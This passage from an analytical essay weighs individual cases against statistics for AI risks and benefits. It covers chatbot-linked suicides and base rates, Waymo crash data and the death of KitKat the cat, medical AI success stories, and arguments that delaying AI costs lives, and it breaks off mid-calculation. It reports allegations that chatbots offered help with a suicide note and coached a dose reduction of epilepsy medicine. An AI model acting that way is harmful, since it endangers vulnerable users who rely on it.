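That is about 250 a day. The true figure could differ a good deal, since users are not a random sample of people and suicide rates vary with age, sex and country. Even at half the world rate, it would be 46,000 a year. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, not all of which concern a death. Tens of thousands of suicides a year among users would be compatible with chatbots causing many of them, causing very few, or preventing more than they cause.

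If chatbots raised or lowered their users' suicide rate by 1%, they would cause or prevent about 920 deaths a year. That is about 0.13% of the world's suicides, too small a change to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

Among 92,000 people who die, many will have used a chatbot in their last weeks and some will have told it how they felt, so families would find painful conversations even if every chatbot behaved perfectly. The base rate therefore weakens any argument that relies only on someone having used a chatbot before dying. It does not weaken an argument based on what the chatbot wrote, such as an offer to help with a suicide note, because a chatbot that behaved perfectly would not write that.

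OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people. At the global suicide rate, about 1,400 people in a group of 800 million die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,400 had been among the 1.2 million, only about one in 850 of those showing such signs would have died that week.

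This estimate indicates how many people turn to a chatbot while in serious distress, when it could harm or help them. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. The company produced the figure with its own detection methods and noted that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare.

OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave the responses the company wanted in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be far lower than 9%, and nobody outside the company can work it out from these numbers. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails over 100,000 people a week.

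Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them (3%) reported that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of the families, and they have similar limits. The students chose to use Replika and most were lonely, so they are not typical users. The 30 could only guess what would have happened without Replika, and the survey could not include any users it had fatally harmed.

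The 3% generalizes badly. Among a billion users, it would mean 30 million people saved, about 40 times the number who die by suicide worldwide each year. Most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, so a chatbot that interrupts those thoughts doesn't necessarily prevent a death.

A randomized trial would avoid these problems in principle. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran one with 210 adults and found that a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. But staff monitored the conversations, and the trial was far too small to measure deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change from the world suicide rate over one year, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group. They could learn more by studying more common outcomes, such as suicide attempts, or by comparing health records before and after a company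 changes its safeguards.

### Repairing a rare fault

A parent could accept all of these figures and still reply that a design fault should be fixed, however rare it is. Bauer-Kahan made much the same argument when California's new laws were signed, pointing out that manufacturers have to make cribs and car seats safe. If a car seat saves a thousand children but its buckle sometimes fails, the lives saved justify selling it, but the manufacturer should still fix the buckle.

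The reply is sound when the company can repair the fault without losing the benefit. For example, training a chatbot never to help with a suicide note takes nothing away from the users it comforts. A company with a billion users also has an unusually strong reason to repair rare faults. A fault that led to the death of one user in ten million each year would cause 100 deaths a year, even though most people would never meet anyone affected.

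A ban removes a chatbot's benefits along with its faults. If companion chatbots sometimes keep lonely teenagers alive, the GUARD Act could lead to some deaths while preventing others, so its supporters need evidence about the net effect. Supporters of a law that requires chatbots to respond better to suicidal messages need much less evidence, and Raine's conversations may be enough if they are as his parents describe.

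Some remedies also have drawbacks. Adam's Law requires alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If minors showed signs of suicidal planning as often as OpenAI's users in general, a service with a million young users would send about 1,500 alerts a week. Many of those families would be glad to know. But some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot, and others have a parent who is part of the problem. Whether alerts do more good than a direct link to a counselor depends on how often each of these things happens.

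### What the news covers and what campaigns advertise

The public learns about these deaths mostly from the news, so it would help to know how much coverage they get compared with other harms from AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven kinds of risk. An article could cover more than one kind.

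The category closest to the chatbot cases, which includes unsafe use and overreliance on AI, got the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles. In the United States, 37.3% of articles covered social, economic and environmental harm, such as growing inequality, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Right-leaning American outlets gave less space than others to social, economic and environmental harm and more to misuse, including complaints that governments would use AI to promote left-wing views.

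These figures are probably out of date for chatbots, because the sample ends in the month Garcia filed her suit and includes nothing about Raine. The language model was also least accurate on this category, and the researchers could read only the 17.5% of articles that were still online and free. They didn't compare coverage with how often each harm occurs. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that stories of people harmed by their own use of AI dominated the news from the start. Some of the named victims in the coverage were harmed in other ways. Porcha Woodruff, for example, was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after facial recognition software misidentified her.

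One might also expect political ads to feature grieving parents or grateful patients. Two networks funded by the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would hold back innovation, and has received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture capital firm. Public First Action supports safety regulation and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the money on condition that it not go to elections.

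Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Ads from the Leading the Future and Public First Action networks often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

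The networks may have concluded that voters care more about other subjects, which would fit the surveys in which people ranked AI below war and unemployment. They may also have wanted to avoid reminding voters where the money came from. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York candidate. But by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Talking about Trump was an easier way to elect a friendly candidate, though an advertisement about a patient whom AI had saved would have tested whether voters' opinion of AI could change.

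## Self-driving cars: single accidents against crash statistics

Single cases are easier to compare with statistics for self-driving cars than for chatbots, because nobody can say how many people who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot would have lived without it. Companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a rough comparison for what would have happened without the AI. One company, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate their crash rate. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

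### KitKat

Shortly before midnight on October 27, 2025, a driverless Waymo ran over KitKat, a tabby cat who had lived for six years at Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco. Three days later, the company said he had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. Security footage from the shop contradicted this. Mission Local (2025) reported that KitKat was under the car for about 25 seconds, while a woman crouched by the front wheel and tried to get him out. The car drove off within seconds of her stepping back. Waymo said it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed.

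On November 4, nearly 70 people gathered outside the shop and chanted the cat's name. Jackie Fielder, who represents the neighborhood on the city's Board of Supervisors, announced a resolution asking state legislators to let voters decide whether driverless cars could operate on their streets. The Teamsters union, which represents drivers whose jobs the cars threaten, supported Fielder. The year before, a state senator had withdrawn a bill to give cities and counties more control over driverless cars. None of the experts Mission Local contacted supported Fielder's proposal. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, thought that county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare" but that counties should be able to keep the cars out of particular areas.

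The same news report pointed out that human drivers had killed at least a dozen pedestrians in San Francisco that year. The R Street Institute's *One cat death is a tragedy. 43,000 human deaths is a statistic* made a similar point, adding that human drivers had killed 43 people in the city the year before and Waymos had killed none.

These totals are a poor comparison because human drivers travel so many more miles. In four cities where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers drove more than 4,000 times as far as its driverless cars. They would have killed far more people even if both were equally dangerous per mile. The same flaw affects R Street's estimate that, of the 5.4 million cats cars kill or injure each year, human drivers are responsible for all but one.

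The reply also doesn't address the critics' best point, that KitKat's death exposed a specific fault. Cummings thought the car had almost certainly detected the cat in front of it, but could not detect him once he was underneath and did not keep track of him. Even very young children understand that something out of sight still exists. Companies don't put sensors under their cars because the sensors would quickly get dirty.

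KitKat's death is useful evidence for engineers, regardless of how many cats human drivers kill, because a similar fault had already injured a person. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, knocking her under a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. The robotaxi did not detect her beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted it, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

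Crash statistics can miss a fault until it causes a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Federal investigators also study individual accidents to find their causes. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica in January 2026.

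Injury statistics count only people, so they leave out KitKat. When a Waymo killed a small dog in 2023, the report to the state listed the dog under property damage, according to Fortune (2023).

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

In September 2026 Waymo published data on 271.3 million miles of driving without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, which is 841 (82%) fewer than the estimated 1,023 for human drivers.

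To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. Dense neighborhoods have more crashes per mile, so the researchers give more weight to the places where Waymos drive most. They then raise the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this last adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

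Crash rates can also count either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so a fair human rate must count both cars. Otherwise the human drivers in this example would seem twice as safe as a Waymo that also crashed after 100 miles.

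Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to anyone involved. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. Its cars were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

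### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It could not simply count the reports companies had filed, because they had to report even minor scrapes that a human driver would ignore. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read the remaining 736 reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if the only evidence of harm was a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

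Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

The result in *Rise of the machines* depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to keep. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, so their advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 crashes. That seems unlikely. The study counted crashes that only might have been worth reporting. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, which makes their crash rate look lower than it is.

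| City | Injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo) | Reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | Not included |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Austin was the exception in the IIHS study, but Waymo had driven few miles there by the end of 2024. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million, and its injury figures for Austin were better than its average. San Francisco is harder to explain because Waymo's injury result is best there, but its result in the IIHS study is much weaker. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. If police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers would seem safer than they are. Waymo's cars may also have many minor collisions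 in the city but few that hurt anyone.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that Waymo's crashes were more likely than human drivers' to have happened in the dark, even though some of Waymo's sensors do not need light. It also points out that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right comparison for a city estimating what would happen if Waymos replaced its current traffic, but it is less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo home.

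IIHS did its analysis independently, but it relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the results showed the cars were safer "on a limited scale", but that current data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### What critics dispute

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, MIT transportation researcher Zipper (2026) collected the main objections to Waymo's figures six months before the IIHS study came out. Zipper quoted Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who said he had not yet seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the cars' safety. The IIHS study partly addresses that complaint, but Liu also wanted controlled experiments.

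Liu also objected that Waymos mostly drive on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also drive on fast roads. Waymo's comparison partly addresses this by excluding freeways and adjusting for location, but the results cannot show how safe Waymo's cars would be on freeways.

Waymos also drive many of their miles empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, so it averages half a person. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger half the time, so it averages one and a half. He would expect a third as much harm to people inside robotaxis as to people inside ordinary taxis, even if both crashed equally often.

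Trips with no one in the car could account for some of the fall in injuries, but not most of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside a Waymo, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. An empty car is also as dangerous to a pedestrian as an occupied one.

Remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, and Cummings argues that nobody can judge the cars' safety without knowing how much these people do. It makes no difference to a passenger or pedestrian whether software or a remote worker prevents a crash, but a company that expands its fleet without enough remote staff might not keep its safety record. Because a software update could also make the cars more dangerous overnight, Koopman wants companies to restart their mileage count after a major one.

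Safer cars could still lead to more crashes if people use them to travel much farther. In Zipper's example, cars with 20% fewer crashes per mile increase total driving by 30%, and total crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo's figures make this much less likely. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes rose. The calculation is less favorable when passengers would otherwise have taken a train or a bus, which are much safer than cars.

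Zipper's last objection is that the cars may not be worth the money even if they are safer. Cities can also reduce deaths with lower speed limits, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. A city can adopt these measures and allow Waymo too, but Zipper worries that the promise of safer cars will give politicians an excuse to put off unpopular measures.

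### Why there is less evidence about deaths

Zipper puts the human death rate at about one for every 80 million miles driven in the United States. Over the distance in Waymo's data, that rate predicts

271.3 million / 80 million ≈ 3.4 deaths.

Waymo's cars were in two known fatal crashes over that distance. In both, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, according to Westword. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third death, which happened in Dallas that August, after the period the data cover and outside the five cities. The count may have risen since then. In November 2026, a crash involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026).

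Chance could easily explain the difference between two deaths and 3.4. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, so that 3.4 deaths were expected, it would have two or fewer about a third of the time and none about 3% of the time.

The same uncertainty weakens the case against Waymo. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles would give the company a higher death rate than the average driver. Human drivers would average 1.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same underlying death rate would have two or more almost half the time.

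Raifman's calculation also mishandles crashes involving more than one vehicle. The human rate counts a death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, but Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles. If fatal crashes were the same, a fairer expectation over 271 million miles would be about six, not 3.4. The true figure is probably lower, because many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle. Even if it were six, an average fleet would be in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time.

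Leaving out the two fatal crashes because Waymo did not cause them would be unfair unless the human rate also left out drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. The national death rate is a rough standard, since it includes deaths on fast rural roads, where Waymos seldom drive.

Injury crashes provide much stronger evidence than deaths because the human rate predicts about 300 of them for each death. Waymo's figures imply that about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death would be expected at the human rate. Its cars had 3, a gap far too large to be luck. Zipper criticizes the company for combining deaths with serious injuries, but it has a good reason to do so, since a count of injuries alone would make a car look safer if it killed people instead of injuring them.

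The fall in serious crashes makes it likely, but not certain, that Waymo's cars also reduce deaths. Liu suggests that robotaxi passengers may wear seat belts less often, which would make the remaining crashes deadlier. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, a distance over which 25 deaths would be expected at the human rate. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace they would need about eight more years to reach 2 billion, though the fleet is growing.

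### A surgeon's appeal

Supporters of self-driving cars also use stories of individual victims. In December 2025 Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania, published an essay in the New York Times that opens with a dying teenager. As Slotkin retold the story in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, the teenager had gone through a windshield and landed face down 30 feet away, and the trauma team knew they could do nothing. The essay then cites statistics, including the more than 39,000 Americans who had died in crashes the previous year, and calls for a rapid expansion of self-driving cars. Its argument is a version of the wider claim that delaying AI leads to deaths.

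Slotkin compares Waymo's record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the drug works so well that withholding it would be unethical. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier paired this with the opposite argument, from an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who wrote that regulators would have halted a drug trial that led to as many deaths as self-driving cars have. Schneier found both arguments compelling, but the second leaves out the essential comparison in a drug trial, between deaths among patients who take the drug and deaths among those who don't. A drug for a fatal disease can be excellent even if many patients who take it die.

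Slotkin makes that comparison, but nobody assigned trips to Waymos and human drivers at random, and no independent board watches the results as they come in. The reduction in injuries is large enough that most of these doubts do not overturn it, but the evidence on deaths would not justify ending a trial early.

KitKat's case is stronger evidence about self-driving cars than the teenager's. It involved a driverless car, and the video shows what the car did. A human driver could not have seen under the car either, but might have remembered that the cat had been sitting in front of it, and the woman could have asked the driver to wait. The teenager's case involved no self-driving car. Slotkin did not say in the interview what caused the crash or whether the teenager wore a seat belt, so nobody can judge whether a Waymo would have prevented it.

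Neither case shows how often such incidents happen. Slotkin supplied that information separately and based his conclusion mostly on the crash data. The protesters offered no comparable rate for Waymo. But Fielder also objected that companies were changing neighborhoods without residents' consent, which a low crash rate does not address.

Both sides also use vivid material selectively. Waymo declined to give Mission Local its own video of KitKat's death, but it released clips of its cars narrowly avoiding people alongside its crash data in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. His advice applies equally to videos of the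 cars avoiding a collision.

Each side proposed remedies that go further than its evidence. A county ban, like a ban on companion chatbots, would remove the benefits along with the fault. Waymo could instead program its cars to stay still, or to ask a remote worker to check, when an animal or person disappears beneath them.

Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol later organized an open letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. In it, they ask governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules based on evidence. Their main evidence was a study by Waymo employees covering 56.7 million miles of driving, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*. Some critics had called Slotkin's essay too favorable to Waymo, but he says that neither he nor Topol is paid for this work or has a financial interest in any self-driving car company.

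The letter also calls for standard crash reporting from every company, which would let researchers test claims like Slotkin's. It criticizes efforts to block robotaxis in places including New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota. Waymo's crash data come from cities with little or no snow, so they provide little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

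## Patients saved by AI and the claim that delay costs lives

Supporters of medical AI have better examples than the teenager in Slotkin's essay, who had no connection with a self-driving car. They can point to patients whose treatment did involve an AI system. Some also estimate how many people will die if governments slow AI down.

### An old drug for a rare disease

Greco's *Chasing Every Cure* describes a 47-year-old Canadian surgeon who suddenly developed fever and severe abdominal pain. He had idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system releases too many inflammatory proteins, which can make organs fail. Over two years his hematologist, Luke Chen, tried every drug known to work against it, and each helped for only a few months. When they ran out of options, Chen called David Fajgenbaum, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who has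 the same disease.

Fajgenbaum's team had used machine learning to rank about 4,000 existing drugs by how likely they were to treat the patient's disease. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) reports that the top drug was adalimumab, which blocks a protein called TNF and is already prescribed for arthritis. Chen had never considered adalimumab because stronger drugs had already failed. The patient was in remission within a few weeks of starting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he was still in remission two and a half years later.

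The patient was about to enter hospice care and would probably have died soon without a new treatment. It is less clear that he needed AI to get adalimumab. Fajgenbaum's laboratory had separately found unusually high TNF activity in patients with the most severe disease, which is itself a reason to try a TNF blocker such as adalimumab. Fajgenbaum had also found a treatment for his own case, the old transplant drug sirolimus, by reviewing his blood tests and medical records. The AI ranking may have made adalimumab easier to find and justify, but the team might have chosen it anyway.

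The case became famous because the drug worked. Penn Medicine's announcement does not include the number of other patients who tried a highly ranked drug without success, so readers can't tell from it how often the rankings are right. Every Cure, the nonprofit Fajgenbaum co-founded to extend the method, has about 75 million possible drug-disease pairs to consider, and even a mediocre system would put some effective drugs near the top of a list that long.

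A trial could show whether adalimumab helps other Castleman patients. Fajgenbaum estimates that a few thousand people worldwide have a similarly deadly flare-up each year, and he hopes many of them could benefit. But Chen points out that a trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, for a drug that doctors would probably give to fewer than 100 such patients a year in North America. Every Cure and its partners have started preparing for trials anyway, according to Global Genes. Such trials can be difficult to complete. *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2025) describes results from only two patients because the trial ended early.

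### A chatbot and a thyroid test

OpenAI reports that Lauren Bannon gave ChatGPT months of symptoms and blood results after an early diagnosis did not fit. The chatbot suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, and a thyroid test. Her cancer was found after that suggestion. Bannon later had surgery and radioactive iodine treatment, and believes they came in time to stop the cancer from spreading.

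ChatGPT suggested a different disease rather than diagnosing the cancer, which doctors found while following up. They might have found it later without the chatbot, and nobody knows how much the delay would have mattered, because most thyroid cancers grow slowly and finding one sooner doesn't always save a life. After ultrasound screening became common in South Korea, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses there rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, but deaths from the disease hardly changed.

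OpenAI could choose Bannon's story from those of hundreds of millions of users. People harmed by ChatGPT's advice are more likely to become known through a lawsuit. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who followed ChatGPT's advice about her epilepsy medicine. In another suit, a Florida man claims that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

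An experiment gives a better idea of how well chatbots advise people in general. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The models dated from 2024, and today's are much stronger. But some of the failures occurred because people left out important symptoms or overlooked good suggestions, which a stronger model may not fix. Bannon gave the chatbot months of blood results, far more information than most people would supply.

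### A stroke in Philadelphia

On June 25, 2026, Thomas Keane, the US official in charge of health information technology, opened a public meeting with a story from his work as a radiologist. *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services' transcript of the meeting, records that he had been reading brain scans at a Philadelphia hospital a few months earlier. Using software that highlights likely strokes, he took less than a minute to find a clot in a blood vessel one to two millimeters wide. He alerted other doctors, who pulled the clot out through a catheter and restored the patient to normal functioning.

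Keane contrasted this with 20 years ago, when doctors could do little for a stroke beyond giving a clot-dissolving drug. Most of the progress since then came from better scans and from the catheters, which don't depend on AI. The right comparison is with a radiologist reading the same scan today without the software. That radiologist might have missed such a small clot, or found it a few minutes later.

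*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which four Houston-area hospitals began using software that detects blocked brain arteries, each at a different time. Among 243 patients, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. Minutes matter in a stroke because brain cells die while the clot blocks their blood supply. But the trial found no clear difference in how many patients recovered their independence, and it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

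The size of the artery also matters. Two larger trials published in 2025, ESCAPE-MeVO and DISTAL, tested clot removal in medium-sized and smaller brain arteries, which probably include the one Keane described. On average, patients who had the procedure did no better than those who received only standard treatment. Keane's patient may still have benefited, but a good recovery after the procedure is weak evidence that the procedure caused it.

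Keane used the story to introduce a policy to speed up the use of AI in medicine and cut regulations the department considers burdensome. He picked one success from his own practice and didn't say how many strokes the software had missed or how many false alarms it had raised. A colleague then cited a study in which an AI coach for people at risk of diabetes did no worse than a human coach. The study is better evidence than the story, but it concerns a different tool.

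### Patients in industry campaigns

Later accounts exaggerated the Castleman case. Penn Medicine's *Terminally Ill Patient ‘Cured’ of Immune Illness After AI IDs Drug* calls one man's treatment a clinical trial and describes him as "cured", although his remission depends on weekly injections. TechNet's *AI in Action* implies that there were several patients, with a headline about researchers "saving the lives of people with rare diseases". It also gives the AI system all the credit by leaving out the laboratory's work on TNF. TechNet, an industry group, pays for the campaign, which it calls AI for America.

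The campaign later promoted a system that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead from a single mammogram. TechNet's *AI in Action October 2025* (2025) notes that researchers trained and tested it on more than two million mammograms from 22 countries. This is much broader evidence than one patient's recovery, but it concerns how well the system predicts cancer. To show that the system saves lives, researchers would need to find fewer deaths among women whose doctors use it.

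*AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes medicine as a way for AI companies to repair their image while the public worries about jobs, electricity bills and data centers. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers of digital health companies, called it "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". Companies also have commercial reasons to enter a huge market, and a treatment that works is just as valuable if it also improves its maker's reputation.

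The industry's largest advertising campaign, run by Build American AI, has relied on themes other than saving patients. The group is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, the network that opposes stricter AI rules. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements within months of its launch and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that collected most of its first 500,000 supporters, or about a dollar each. Those ads asked people to help "beat China" and keep jobs in the United States. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was turning to the dispute over data centers,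 starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Alex Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Amodei's father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within about four years, a new treatment raised the illness's survival rate from about 50% to 95%. Amodei told this story to explain why it angers him when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down.

His story has a clearer counterfactual than most. If the treatment had come a few years sooner, his father would have had a far higher chance of survival, though survival still would not have been certain. However, no rule about AI delayed the treatment, and researchers found it without modern AI. The story shows how much a few years can matter to a patient, but it doesn't show how many years of delay a particular law would cause.

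### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen calls slowing AI "a form of murder" without basing the claim on any particular patient. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his more hopeful claim that AI can save lives "if we let it". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, among other causes.

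The argument is stronger without the word "murder". About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI eventually leads to treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths, a law that delayed the treatments by a year would result in about 620,000 more deaths. These would be statistical victims, so no journalist would interview their parents and no senator would read out their names. Legislators who respond only to victims they can see will therefore regulate AI too strictly.

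That reasoning is valid, but it depends on the treatments arriving. Bettelheim reports that AI is already speeding up drug development and helping doctors read scans, and Amodei hopes for "incredible results in the coming years". Price still hears people ask for an example of an AI breakthrough that led directly to a drug. The evidence that self-driving cars prevent injuries is stronger than the evidence that any of these medical tools save lives. Faster AI also would not remove the obstacle seen in the Castleman case. Adalimumab was already in pharmacies, but other patients go without it largely because of the cost of a trial and doubt about whether insurers would pay.

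The argument also assumes that the law in question would delay the treatments. Fortune asked in 2023 whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. Some proposals would now have that effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" applies equally to such a ban and to a time limit on teenagers' chatbot use.

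Delay can also save lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Estimates of the deaths a law causes should therefore subtract the deaths it prevents. If a one-year delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, more than the 620,000 in the example above. Both figures rest on guesses, so the comparison shows only that deaths from delay don't automatically outweigh the risk.

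Even if a delay causes more deaths than it prevents, calling it "murder" implies that legislators intend those deaths. Andreessen has a point that blocking a rescuer is worse than failing to help. But if unintended deaths from a cautious law count as murder, so do unintended deaths from a product that a company released too early. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* says that venture capitalists like Andreessen stand to gain most from limiting the debate about AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

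### Bostrom's calculation

In February 2026, Bostrom published a far more careful version of the claim that delay costs lives. He asks whether people alive today would have a longer life expectancy if superintelligence were launched at once or if it were never launched.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everybody dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching gives a longer expected life when

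(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

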